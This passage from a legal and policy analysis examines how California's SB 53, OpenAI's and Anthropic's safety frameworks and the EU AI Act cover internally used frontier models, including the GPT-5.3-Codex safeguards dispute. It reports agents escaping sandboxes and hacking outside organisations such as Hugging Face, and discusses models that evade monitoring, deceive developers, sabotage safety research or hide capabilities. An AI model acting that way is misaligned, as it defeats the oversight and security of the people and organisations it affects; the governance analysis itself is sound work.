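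| Models used only in-house | Significant new agents, and any model at Critical | "In some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Automated research | Its own category, with High and Critical thresholds | One possible cause of losing control of a model |
| Response at the highest level | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist | None specific to that level |

The compliance document sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is also stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion. A model that took over all of OpenAI's research without hiding anything from the monitors would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI would have to halt development. But that model would not clearly belong in Tier 3, and no tier mentions the speed of research.

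The wording on internal use is also narrow. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases" and only for the risk that they get around oversight, which SB 53 gives as one example of the internal risks a framework must cover. Other passages are broader, since the document's definition of risk includes harm from developing and using models as well as releasing them, and OpenAI writes that it may assess a model at any point in its life. The compliance document also sets a lower threshold for harm. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

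Anthropic also keeps two documents. One is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) called a "voluntary framework" when it introduced version 3.0. The other is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 for SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) lists cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control among the risks that framework covers. The article doesn't mention automated research, but it is a short news summary and may not cover every risk.

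A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. If OpenAI's models reached Critical for self-improvement and the company carried on despite its promise to halt, California's attorney general would first have to show that the promise was part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework. There is some basis for this argument, because OpenAI writes that its Preparedness Framework and its compliance document "together describe OpenAI's practices". But OpenAI also names the compliance document as its framework under the California law, and describes the Preparedness Framework as a place for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The law's ban on materially false statements might still apply if a company misled the public about its voluntary policy.

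Keeping the documents separate is a serious problem for the claim that existing rules already cover internal deployment, because OpenAI's most specific promises about automated research are in the document with the weaker legal force. There is still a good reason for the separation. If every ambition in a safety policy could lead to a penalty, a cautious legal department would remove the ambitious parts, and the public would learn less about what the company thinks is dangerous.

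### Can a company's own terms count as rules?

Developers' frameworks address automated research more directly than SB 53 does, because they name the capability and some of their safeguards apply before release. Companies can also revise their frameworks in weeks, while a legislature may need years to define something like a doubling in the pace of AI progress. GovAI credits company frameworks with serving as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

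Developers can easily revise their frameworks, which is also the main objection to relying on them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. In 2024, the company completed a set of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible. But an outside regulator would not normally let a company that had missed a deadline choose a new one.

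Not every revision loosens a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In 2025, OpenAI moved self-improvement out of a broader model autonomy category and into its own.

OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are demanding and would be especially hard to meet for automated research, because OpenAI usually cannot see what a rival's internal models are doing. A company under competitive pressure could still rewrite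 the conditions.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company keeps the promises it has not changed. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, so its policy called for misalignment safeguards on large-scale internal use. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face break-in, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put those safeguards in place. The experts could read the policy, but most of the evidence they needed to check compliance was inside OpenAI.

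Anthropic does not consider voluntary policies and disclosure laws enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists automated research among the main risks from AI and argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". It proposes a legal requirement for large developers to test their models for four kinds of risk, including automated research and development, and to show how they have reduced those risks. A government agency would oversee the developers and have the authority to act on the results.

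## How far can a company be held to a framework it wrote itself?

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must write almost all of the safety standards the law holds them to, and the state can penalize them for breaking those standards. A promise that was voluntary in 2025 can therefore become a legal duty if the company includes it in its published SB 53 framework.

### From a document to a duty

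The main duty is in section 22757.12(a), which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Publishing a framework that the company's engineers never use would not be enough. If a company's framework says that two senior managers will approve every internal use of a new model, and only one signs, the company has broken state law, even though no statute requires two signatures.

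Section 22757.12(e) also bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must not make such statements about whether it follows its framework, either. If the company in the example announced that two managers always sign, it would commit a second violation.

The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a careless claim does not qualify even if the company sincerely believed it. The exception covers only statements. A company that broke its own framework because it honestly misread it could still owe a penalty, though the size would depend on how severe the violation was.

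A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish a required document, send one to the state, or report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but section 22757.15, which sets the penalty, does not mention them.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so OES, watchdog groups and competitors cannot. The penalty section does not expressly let the attorney general ask a court to stop a company from using a model, whereas the law's whistleblower provisions explicitly allow injunctions. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, but Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. An injured person would therefore have to sue under some other law.

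### Changing the framework

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the new version can be less protective than the old one. The law sets no standard for the justification.

The 30-day window for publishing changes could also leave a gap. Suppose a framework requires an outside review before staff use a new model extensively, and the review would take six weeks. The company deletes the requirement on Monday, starts using the model extensively on Tuesday, and publishes the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that a company must follow the published version until it publishes another, and that leaving the old text online misled the public. The company could answer that the law expressly gives it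 30 days. The statute doesn't settle this, but it gives a company no way to cancel a violation by changing the rule afterward.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for its newest coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High capability for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

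The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Those safeguards were supposed to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research, or hiding what it can do.

The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's policy. For a model rated High for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the risk column beside it, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass technical safeguards could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

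The Midas Project held that the High rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together and took the safeguards to address a risk that arises only with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It wrote in the system card that the framework's existing wording was "ambiguous" and that it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

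Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the policy's wording. The heading of the safeguards column calls its contents "risk-specific", so it is natural to match each safeguard with a risk in the next column. But another table in the policy supports the Midas Project's reading. It lists a model's lack of autonomy as one argument the company can make to show that it has adequately guarded against misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI should have assessed the safeguards and used low autonomy as part of its case, instead of treating low autonomy as a reason to skip the assessment.

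It was also unclear whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on its experts' judgment and on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The system card contains some evidence that the model did have this autonomy. In simulated hacking exercises, it kept making progress through operations with many steps, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

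If the policy did require the safeguards, OpenAI probably did not meet the requirement. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, and it thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring could only detect harmful actions after they happened, not block them. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

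### What came of the complaint

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the office had acted on the complaint, and no court had ruled on which reading is right. California sued OpenAI in November, but that suit was over the Hugging Face break-in.

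In the meantime, OpenAI changed which document the law applies to. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, its separate compliance document. It defines its middle tier for hacking in nearly the same words as the old High level, but it contains no specific rule requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at that tier. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the promise of those safeguards was never part of its SB 53 framework. Nolan wrote in February that OpenAI's safety commitments had become legally binding under California law, but by July Fortune was describing the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

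OpenAI did not link the new document to the dispute, and it also needed such a document for the EU's Code. Whatever the reason, the company avoided a ruling on the old clause and now has a legal framework without that clause.

The July break-in revived the argument about autonomy because the models involved had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that OpenAI's February defense could not apply to a model that clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. This is a strong criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but a claim under SB 53 would first have to overcome the change of documents.

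### Why vague wording matters more for internal use

Even when a company's promise about a released model is unclear, outsiders can test the model, which they cannot do with an internal one. To show that OpenAI broke its rule on "large-scale internal deployment", the attorney general would have to establish what "large-scale" means, how many employees used the model and for what, and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI holds nearly all of that evidence.

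The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute became public only because OpenAI released the model and described its internal monitoring in the system card. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own staff, it would not have had to publish a report, and the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the company's policy. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also says that California and federal officials don't know how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

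Vague wording also makes a case riskier for the attorney general to bring. In its compliance document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety mitigations and says it "may" seek outside expert input. Proving that a company broke a promise of appropriate safeguards means proving that it misjudged what was appropriate, and few people outside the company will know enough to do that. Some of OpenAI's other commitments are firmer. Its promise to assess the framework at least every 12 months is easy to check. It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough, but that commitment depends on what OpenAI considers acceptable.

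How far a company can be held to its own framework will depend largely on how courts treat unclear clauses. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. Companies would have a good reason to write clearly if a court adopted one, but they would benefit from unclear drafting if courts accepted their later explanations of what they had meant.

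### Should companies write their own rules?

The best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that the rules can change as fast as the technology. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 mainly because it thinks developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), it also praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. A legislature in 2025 would have struggled to specify how a company should monitor thousands of coding agents, and its answer might already be obsolete. A company can update its procedures when it learns something, and it still faces penalties if it lies about them.

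The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports part of this argument. A small watchdog group compared OpenAI's published promise with its published report and raised the alarm within days. OpenAI had to defend its reading of the promise in public, and its system card revealed a weakness in its monitoring, all without the need for a regulator with technical staff.

Letting companies write their own frameworks also has a political defense, since the alternative after the 2024 veto may have been no law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills through June 2026, finds that the most pro-regulatory bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign.

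The main objection is that a company that writes its own framework decides how much it can be punished for. A company that promises to finish a safety review within seven days of any major change to an internal model, and takes nine, has clearly broken its framework. One that promises reviews "as appropriate" and conducts none for a year has a defense. The first company was more careful, but the law gives it a reason to write its next framework like the second company's. Johnston described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed.

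Critics had raised this problem with OpenAI's policy before SB 53 became law. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the policy's attention to misalignment during internal deployment but concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

Companies can also revise a promise before it becomes inconvenient to keep. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. If those promises had been in SB 53 frameworks, the companies could lawfully have made the same changes by publishing them on time.

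The objection is stronger for internal use than for public releases. Publicity can restrain a company that weakens its promises about a product, since customers and researchers will see the results. It restrains the company less when nobody outside can see whether it keeps even the weaker promise. The ban on false statements still helps, because rewriting a promise doesn't change what the company did, but someone has to find out what that was.

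The state could keep the flexibility by setting a few minimum duties and leaving the rest to companies. OpenAI proposed something like this in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. That worry is fair for any fixed duty, though SB 53's main requirements already apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

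### What a million dollars means to these companies

For a company just above that revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of revenue. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.01%, or less than an hour of revenue. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, which would be $300 million for the larger company.

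The total penalty could be higher if a company committed many violations, but AGORA's text of the law does not explain how to count them. If a company ran a model for 100 days without a safeguard that its framework required, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 100 violations, with a maximum of $100 million. Nolan wrote that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of the violation.

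A single penalty would probably cost a large company less than a delayed release or a paused training run. A public finding that the company lied about safety or broke its own rules may be a stronger deterrent, since it could damage the company's standing with customers and governments and help people who sue it under other laws. Both deterrents work only if the attorney general finds out about the violation and brings a case.

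### Could Washington override the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts, or overrides, it. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that would preempt it. The main attempts have come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws. The order also bars states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband program's funds. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever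 the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

No court has ruled on that argument. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court had decided. The executive branch can evidently get a state law changed without winning in court, although Colorado's act was a different kind of law from SB 53.

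In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those areas include most of what California, New York and Illinois require for internal models. Much would depend on whether the word "new" leaves existing laws in place. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, so it might remove duties meant to prevent injuries but still allow injured people to sue.

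On November 19, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

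A federal floor would be hard to apply to SB 53, because the law's protections depend partly on what each company has written in its framework. If Congress required a safety review before any extensive internal use, California's law might be stricter for a company whose framework promised an outside review and weaker for one that promised only to consider it. The federal bill's drafters would have to decide whether to compare their rule with SB 53's text or with the frameworks companies have published under it.

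## Does the EU AI Act apply to a model that has not been released?

The EU AI Act probably applies to an unreleased model once a company's staff in the EU use it to build commercial products, but no provision states this outright. SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, whereas the argument that the EU AI Act covers it relies on a few definitions and a recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law.

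The European Commission has sounded more certain. When reporters asked in September 2026 about a proposal to pause AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission also told Soares that companies' duties for each of the most advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But *Scope and objectives*, the Commission's own set of answers about the Act, states that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to it.

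These statements are easier to reconcile if we separate two questions, as Pistillo (2026) does in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*: what a company must do before releasing a model that the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model that the company keeps to itself. A company that sells a model in the EU must also have managed its risks during development, and the Commission's remark about the model's whole life can be read as referring to this duty. On that reading, the remark doesn't imply that the Act covers a model with no release date.

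The difference matters less for a model the company soon releases. Pistillo cites METR's early 2026 estimate that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

### From an internal tool to a regulated model

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. The article also covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but it does not mention putting a model into service. A model becomes a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. An AI agent usually counts as a system with a general-purpose model inside it, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

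Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use to someone else or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A bank that builds a tool to screen job applicants and gives it only to its own HR department has therefore put the tool into service. Pistillo argues that an AI developer does the same when it gives an internal system to its staff in the EU. The definition of an AI system doesn't depend on who uses it, and the Act contains no general exclusion for internal use.

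Under this argument, the Act covers the system, but that alone would change little for a coding agent. The Commission estimated while preparing its proposal for the Act that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The bank's tool is different because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk area. It does not treat programming as one, so a coding agent would have to meet some transparency rules at most. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk falls on providers of models, so the argument must also show that the Act covers the model inside the system.

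Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model should count as placed on the market if the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument that the Act covers internal models, because a model can do little useful work in a company until someone connects it to code, tools and computing power. On this view, almost any serious internal deployment involves a system.

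The recital has an exception for models used in "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could rely on it for a small model that sorts meeting notes. But under the next sentence, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this comes straight after the exception, the most natural reading is that the exception does not cover those models. The Act presumes systemic risk above a set threshold, and the frontier models that companies use for AI research would normally exceed it. Pistillo does not quote the sentence about systemic risk, although it answers one of the most obvious objections to his argument.

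A harder objection to answer is that EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but do not let them override it. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a broad research exemption that appears only in Recital 109. A company could use the same rule against Recital 97, arguing that the legislature included "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models, and that an explanatory recital cannot add it back.

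The best reply is that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means without contradicting anything in the Act. It also addresses internal use directly, so a court would probably give it considerable weight. Still, the Act defines placing on the market as first making something available "on the Union market", and few people would describe giving a tool to one's own engineers that way.

Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover in-house systems that run on weaker, specialized models but not those that run on the most capable ones. That would be strange for a law concerned with systemic risk. He acknowledges, though, that other scholars describe the rules for general-purpose models as a "light" version of the rules for systems, so the legislature may have intended the rules for models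 to be less demanding.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) support part of this argument. They list ways of placing a model on the EU market, most of which are ordinary commercial channels such as app stores and cloud services. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the list also includes in-house use if the model's work is essential to something the company supplies to others or affects people's rights in the EU.

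The full wording of this example is narrower than Pistillo's excerpt, "internal processes", which makes it look as if any internal use would count. A model that answers customers' emails would qualify, while one that drafts the company's holiday schedule would not. AI research falls between these cases, and a company could dispute whether a research tool is "essential" to an unfinished product.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). A company that ignored the example would be relying on a court to disagree with the Commission.

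Pistillo also considers a broader reading that would make the guidelines' qualifications unnecessary. The Act ties placing on the market to "commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation counts a trader's use of goods in its own business as such activity. By analogy, a developer that used a model in its own business would have placed it on the market. Pistillo doubts this reading because "placing on the market" would then mean almost the same as "putting into service", and the legislature presumably had a reason to use both terms.

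In April 2025, three months before the guidelines came out, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had already listed the development phase, use outside the EU and the limits of the research exemption among the law's main uncertainties. In September 2026, the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there was still no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

### The exemptions for research

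A company could use several exemptions to keep an internal model outside the Act. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" from the definition of a general-purpose model until the company places them on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

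Pistillo reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. A company could train a model and test it in a sealed environment without triggering the Act, but the exemption would end when staff began to use the model for real work. He considers it unclear whether the exemption covers everything from planning a training run to the final rounds of safety training, or only some of it.

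This reading works well when a company finishes a model before giving it to staff, but less well when the company keeps training the model while staff use it. Anthropic gave its employees several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more employees used the model over time. On Pistillo's reading, each of those versions could have been in service while the company was still developing the next one.

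Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" it and put it into service. Pistillo takes "specifically" and "sole purpose" to mean that the company must build the model for science and use it for nothing else. This exemption has no time limit. Recital 25 deals separately with "product-oriented" research, which it exempts only until the company puts the result into service or places it on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

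The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include scaling up production in a factory. By analogy, training a small model to be deceptive in order to study deception would count as scientific research, as would mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how a model computes its answers. Designing a training process that fixes weaknesses in current systems, or using the company's chips more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

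As Pistillo admits, the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is one of the biggest machines ever built, but nobody would call it product development. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, scientific research is also a much broader category that includes technological development and privately funded work. AI companies would prefer that definition. Purpose isn't a reliable guide either, because a learning method that began as pure research could become the basis of the next commercial model.

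### An internal coding agent

Suppose a company's engineers in Dublin use a coding agent every day to build the next model the company plans to sell. The agent runs on a model the company has not released, and it merges code into the company's repository and launches training runs.

The scientific exemption in Article 2(6) does not cover this case, because the company trained the agent's model for general work and the engineers are using it to make a product. The exemption refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the company might build a special research tool around its general model and argue that the tool qualifies by itself. Pistillo leaves that question open, and another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view. Even if the argument worked, the tool would need a scientific purpose, and building a commercial model is hard to describe as one.

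Article 2(8) exempts the company's work on the next model for now, because that model is still in development. It does not exempt the agent, which is already in service. It would be odd to exempt a tool because what engineers make with it is unfinished. A factory's machines, for example, have to meet safety rules even while the factory is producing only prototypes.

The company's best argument rests on Article 3(63), which excludes models "used for" research and development. An agent that runs experiments is literally used for research. The article also omits the word "sole", which the matching sentence of Recital 97 includes, so the company could claim that the exclusion still applies to a model with a little commercial use.

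However, this exclusion lasts only until the company places the model on the market. If Recital 97 is right about what that means, the exclusion ended the day the Dublin engineers got the agent. The company could reply that the exclusion would then cover almost nothing, since researchers rarely use a model without a system around it. But it would still cover training and testing, when the model is not yet doing the work the company intends it for.

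The exception for purely internal processes is unlikely to apply either, because an agent that does much of the work on a commercial model is probably essential for providing that product. If the model inside the agent carries systemic risk, the exception is unavailable, since under the recital such models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

The agent is therefore probably covered. A company that trained a separate model only to study deception, and never used it on a product, would have a much better claim to be exempt.

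### When all the users are outside the EU

The conclusion about the coding agent depends heavily on the engineers being in Dublin. The Act also applies to foreign companies, but Article 3(11) covers a company's own use only "in the Union". If the company gave the agent only to staff in San Francisco, it would not have put the system into service under the Act, and Recital 97 would not bring the model under the Act.

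Pistillo notes that it is unclear how authorities will interpret "in the Union". One of his examples is a developer that makes an internal system accessible to staff in its EU offices, so the location of the users seems to matter rather than the location of the servers. He also cites Article 2(1)(b), which applies the Act to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority. That could include an American company's staff in the EU, but the provision doesn't apply if the system has no users there.

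Article 2(1)(c) goes further by covering companies outside the EU when someone uses their system's output inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an agent abroad to do AI research, then shares the results with its European staff, who use them. Output under the Act includes content and recommendations, so a research memo or a block of code would probably qualify.

However, this provision concerns systems, and few duties apply to a coding system. Under Recital 97, the duties for the model itself apply only if the company has put the system into service or made it available on the market. Sending a memo from San Francisco to Dublin does neither. The Act would most likely cover the agent without requiring the company to assess the systemic risks of the model inside it.

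The Commission might try to use its guidelines to apply the Act to such a model. It could argue that an agent in San Francisco was essential for providing a model that the company sells in the EU, and that the company had therefore placed the model running the agent on the EU market. The guidelines' example leaves some room for this, because it doesn't clearly require the internal process to happen in Europe. But this argument would extend the Act to the in-house tools of almost any foreign company with European customers, and a court might well hesitate to find that a model was on the EU market when nobody in the EU had ever used it.

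A company could therefore weaken the argument that the Act applies by blocking European staff from using its internal models. This would be a small inconvenience for a company that does most of its research in California. The Act would still cover the next model if the company released it in the EU, but by then the agent would have finished its work.

### The dispute over escaped models

The first public dispute over these provisions was about testing rather than everyday internal use. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organizations. The AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, and some lawyers questioned whether it had the power to investigate.

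Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape from a test meant the company had put it into service. In his view, the law's drafters had never imagined this problem.

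An anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a lab. The official believed a model had escaped and affected the EU market in the case of Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The break-in there affected customers in the EU.

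Scannell has the better argument on the Act's wording. A company puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose, and places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of business. When an agent breaks out of a test, nobody has supplied it to anyone, and its maker did not intend it to leave the test. The comparison with a virus is a good reason for a regulator to have power over escapes, but it does not show that any provision gives the Commission that power.

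The Commission might do better to argue that a model was already in service before it escaped. Andrš points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using that model for product work, the exemption for testing may have ended before the break-in. The Commission could then treat the escape as evidence of poor risk management, without having to prove that it also counted as a market launch. This argument depends on who was using the model and where, which outsiders don't know.

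The Commission also seems more interested in testing than the official's remark implies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said on October 9 that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That question concerns how companies run their tests. The Commission may believe that duties exist during testing but that it should act on them only after an escape. This would fit its statement to Soares about the model's whole life, but not Scannell's reading, under which there are no duties during testing.

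### Internal use that never escapes

The official's position does not mention ordinary internal use. Engineers rely on the coding agent in Dublin for their daily work, so it is not in a test. It has not escaped, and every command it runs stays on the company's own network. It could work like this for a year without meeting the official's condition for enforcement.

Such an agent could still sabotage the next model or speed up research beyond what staff can check. The victim of a break-in may notice it and complain, but outsiders probably wouldn't see either of these problems until the next model was in use. If the Commission waited for an effect on the EU market, it would act after the internal work that caused the problem was over.

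Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", and the AI Office's strongest powers fit that description. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to ask a company to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall the model. None of these measures would stop a company from using a model that it had never offered to anyone. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but he too spoke of recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

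Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a similar weakness with released models, since a company can announce that it has shut one down and then switch to another. He suggested that regulators clarify what else they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem. That measure would make sense for an internal model too, if the Act applies to such models.

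The official was answering a question about escapes and may not have meant to exclude anything else. Recital 97 and the guidelines give the Commission a reasonable basis for treating everyday internal use as covered. The Commission could strengthen that position without new legislation by revising the guidelines to state whether building a commercial model with an internal agent counts as an essential process, and whether the users' location matters. A company could still challenge the Commission's reading in court, but could no longer claim to be unaware of it.

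## What does the EU code of practice require before a model is released?

Companies that sign the EU's Code agree to manage a model's risks from the start of training, but they only have to send the regulator a detailed report on the model when they place it on the market. The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If a model stays inside the company, the AI Office may see the company's general procedures but very little about the model.

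*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties in ten commitments. It covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. The table lists the main duties chronologically, along with a notice that the Act itself requires.

| When | What the company must do | Binding during development? |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of expecting to pass the Act's computing threshold | Notify the Commission | Yes |
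| Within four weeks of that notice | Confirm a safety framework | Yes |
| Throughout the model's life | Run lighter evaluations at set trigger points and protect the model's weights | Yes |
| Before placing the model on the market | Carry out a full risk assessment | Only if earlier results call for one |
| By the time of placing it on the market | Give the AI Office a Model Report | No |
| Afterwards | Keep the Model Report up to date | No |

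### Duties during development

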